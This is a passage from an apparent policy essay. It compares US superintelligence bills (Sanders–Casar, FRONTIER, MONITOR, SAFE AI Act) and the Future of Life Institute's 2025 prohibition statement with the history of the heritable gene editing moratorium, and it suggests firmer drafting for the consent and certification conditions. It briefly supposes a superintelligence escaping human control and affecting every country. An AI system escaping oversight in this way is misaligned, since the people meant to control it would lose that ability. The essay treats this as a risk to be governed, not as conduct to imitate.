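| Proposal | Who would test or set standards | Who could stop a system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders and Casar bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The federal government, by refusing approval; superintelligence is banned outright |
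| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations, with no binding federal standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, whose approval a developer needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, applying government standards | The Commerce Secretary |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three Commerce Department proposals. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's systems gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. They write that the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not begin for 18 months.

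As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three proposals leave the judgment of safety to officials, with or without private testers. None requires broad scientific consensus or public buy-in first. Representative Don Beyer signed the 2025 statement and is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. He may see the bill as a first step, and the two documents have different purposes. Still, five signers of the 2015 clause also signed the 2018 statement that left it out, and Beyer has similarly gone on to support a text that leaves the decision to officials and experts.

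An act of Congress would be some evidence of public consent, as Parliament's vote on mitochondrial replacement was in Britain. But the public would be consenting to a regulator before anyone knew what it would be asked to approve. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators of both parties expected none of that month's AI bills to advance. Senator Mark Warner explained to her, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

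### How the 2025 wording could weaken

The gene editing condition weakened in five main ways between 2015 and 2023. The 2025 statement could weaken in the same five ways, some more easily than others.

Later committees summarized the 2015 clause as a judgment about its own time and left out the reference to consensus. The 2025 statement is only one sentence long, but shortened versions of it also appeared immediately. The institute's own press release opens with a call for a prohibition until the technology is "reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in", which omits the scientific consensus. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) introduced the statement as a ban until experts agree that the technology "can be developed safely", which omits public buy-in.

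The change from "will" to "can" has since spread to campaigners. In March 2026, a coalition that includes the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). On the signing page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, the clause on superintelligence requires consensus that "it can be done safely and controllably". Scientists who agreed that a safe method exists but expected a hurried company to ignore it could certify "can" but not "will". The coalition may not have intended any difference, and the gene editing wording seems to have changed unintentionally too. To prevent such changes, the institute could publish one authoritative text with a numbered history and ask that every later document quote it in full and mark each change.

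Debate over how to build superintelligence can also displace debate over whether to build it. The scientific condition covers only whether developers will build it safely, so the buy-in condition has to settle whether they should build it at all. The phrase "not lifted before" may also encourage people to see lifting the prohibition as the natural outcome, although almost a third of the institute's respondents wanted superintelligence never to exist. To protect the question of whether to build it, a drafter could require one vote on permitting any superintelligence and a second on a particular proposal, and bar regulators from starting work on approval procedures until the first vote has passed. The drawback, which Bryan Cwik saw for gene editing, is that people would be voting before they knew what responsible development might look like.

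The 2025 wording makes it harder to substitute public input for consent, because "buy-in" describes an outcome. A government that held hearings, met mostly objections and went ahead could not plausibly claim to have it. But the wording does not specify how to measure buy-in, so a party that wants to proceed could choose a friendly poll. A firmer clause would fix the poll's question, sample, threshold and largest tolerable minority in advance, and require the same result at least twice, a year or more apart. It would also assign the polling to a statistical agency instead of an advocate or a company. A referendum would be simpler and harder to dispute, though the Nuffield working party doubted that a vote helps people work through a disagreement.

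The 2025 statement does not specify whose public has to agree. The institute polled only Americans, and Tegmark spoke of benefits to the American people. The later gene editing committees left the decision to each country, but doing the same for superintelligence would be worse. Heritable edits spread to other countries slowly, through descendants, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could affect every country at once, including those whose citizens had rejected it.

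Requiring every government's agreement would give each one a veto, so a treaty might instead name the states whose companies can train the largest systems and require each state to get its own public's approval. People in other countries would still have no vote. They could have a right to object before an international body, which is a small power but more than the present text gives them.

Finally, experts came to speak for society in the gene-editing debate. The 2025 statement improves on this by openly giving scientists one of the two conditions, which separates what they know from what the public wants. Its weak point is Tegmark's panel, which would weigh benefits against harms for everyone. A safer draft would have a scientific body, whose members have no financial interest in AI companies, rule on safety and publish its dissents. A legislature or a referendum would rule on consent,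 and neither ruling could substitute for the other.

Neither text named anyone to certify that its conditions had been met. The 2015 committee made a vague promise of regular review, which the 2025 statement omitted. A clause could require certifiers to report every two years on each condition, with reasons, even when the answer is obviously no, so that readers would notice if a condition were dropped. The same clause could restore the prohibition if scientists withdrew their agreement, though that would not help much if a dangerous system were already running.

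Adding all this would turn one sentence into several pages and probably lose many of the signers, since Bannon and Rice might not agree on who should measure public support. Tegmark is right that a slogan has to come before a statute, but the 2026 bills show that drafting has already started, so the details can no longer wait.

### Gene editing as a precedent for AI

The Future of Life Institute was using gene editing as a precedent before 2025. In 2023 it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that more than 31,000 people signed. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but they did not. It argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and listed human cloning, human germline modification, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous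 in order to study them, in a footnote.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cites another precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists at Asilomar ended their pause by agreeing on rules, and research then sped up, which is what the institute hoped for in 2023. The 2025 statement is closer to the pause on heritable editing, which has no agreed end. In the FAQ, the institute also wrote that it did not think "full consensus on all the difficult issues" was possible, which may be why the 2025 text requires only a "broad" one.

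Tegmark repeated the comparison in October 2025. He told The World that "we've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before" and can do it again. His example was cloning people and altering their DNA, which he said could have made a great deal of money, but which scientists and the public discussed in the 1970s, found disgusting and eventually banned.

His account oversimplifies the history. The scientists at Asilomar were not discussing edited babies, most bans on altering the germline came later, and the United States still has no criminal ban. Nobody was giving up profits either, because nobody could edit an embryo precisely before CRISPR. Once that became possible, the restraint lasted about three years, until He Jiankui broke it. The precedent does show that stigma and law can keep respectable laboratories from trying something for a long time, at least while the method works badly.

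Superintelligence differs in ways that mostly make restraint harder.

- **Money.** Preventive, the embryo editing company, raised about $30 million. The companies that have announced an interest in superintelligence include some of the richest in the world, and they compete with one another and, in the view of many officials, on behalf of their countries. No government thinks it must edit embryos before China does. Most researchers who refrained from heritable editing gave up a paper or a prize, while an AI company that refrained would give up its business plan.
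- **Secrecy.** He Jiankui needed couples, a hospital and an embryologist, and about five dozen outsiders still knew or suspected. An AI company can develop a system entirely within its own walls and use it there for months, with employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. This is why the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models before internal use as well as release.
- **No visible event.** A pregnancy begins on a particular day, and a birth is hard to hide. Nobody will be able to name the day on which a system first outperforms everyone at essentially everything. Tegmark and colleagues tried to create a scale, on which GPT-4 was 27 percent of the way to human-level general intelligence and GPT-5 was 57 percent. A law could use thresholds like these, though companies would dispute the scoring. Ball cited a comparison that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes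 about human-level AI. It is like driving to Chicago, where the city is a clear enough destination until you get close and need a street address.
- **Few existing bans.** In 2015 the organizing committee could point to many national bans on heritable editing. The signers of the 2025 statement had no such body of law to defend. They were asking governments to create one against the wishes of a large industry, though by September 2026 some of that industry's leaders, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, were asking for government limits themselves.

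Some differences favor restraint on superintelligence. Only a few companies can train the largest AI systems, which require enormous numbers of specialized chips, whereas thousands of fertility clinics could in principle attempt an edit. Heritable editing would also benefit identifiable people, couples who cannot otherwise have a healthy child related to both of them, and nobody has as personal a claim to superintelligence.

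The order in which the conditions are tested may matter most. Technical difficulty held careful researchers back from heritable editing, so the consensus condition never had to stop anyone by itself. Tegmark thinks AI developers are closer to knowing how to build a superintelligence than how to control one. If he is right, a company could have a system that works, sells and outperforms its rivals while neither condition is met, and Warner's "holy heck moment" might be the first time anyone tried to enforce them. The equivalent moment for gene editing came in 2018, when a scientist harmed a small number of people and governments had time to respond. Tegmark argues for acting beforehand because a superintelligence might not give governments that time.
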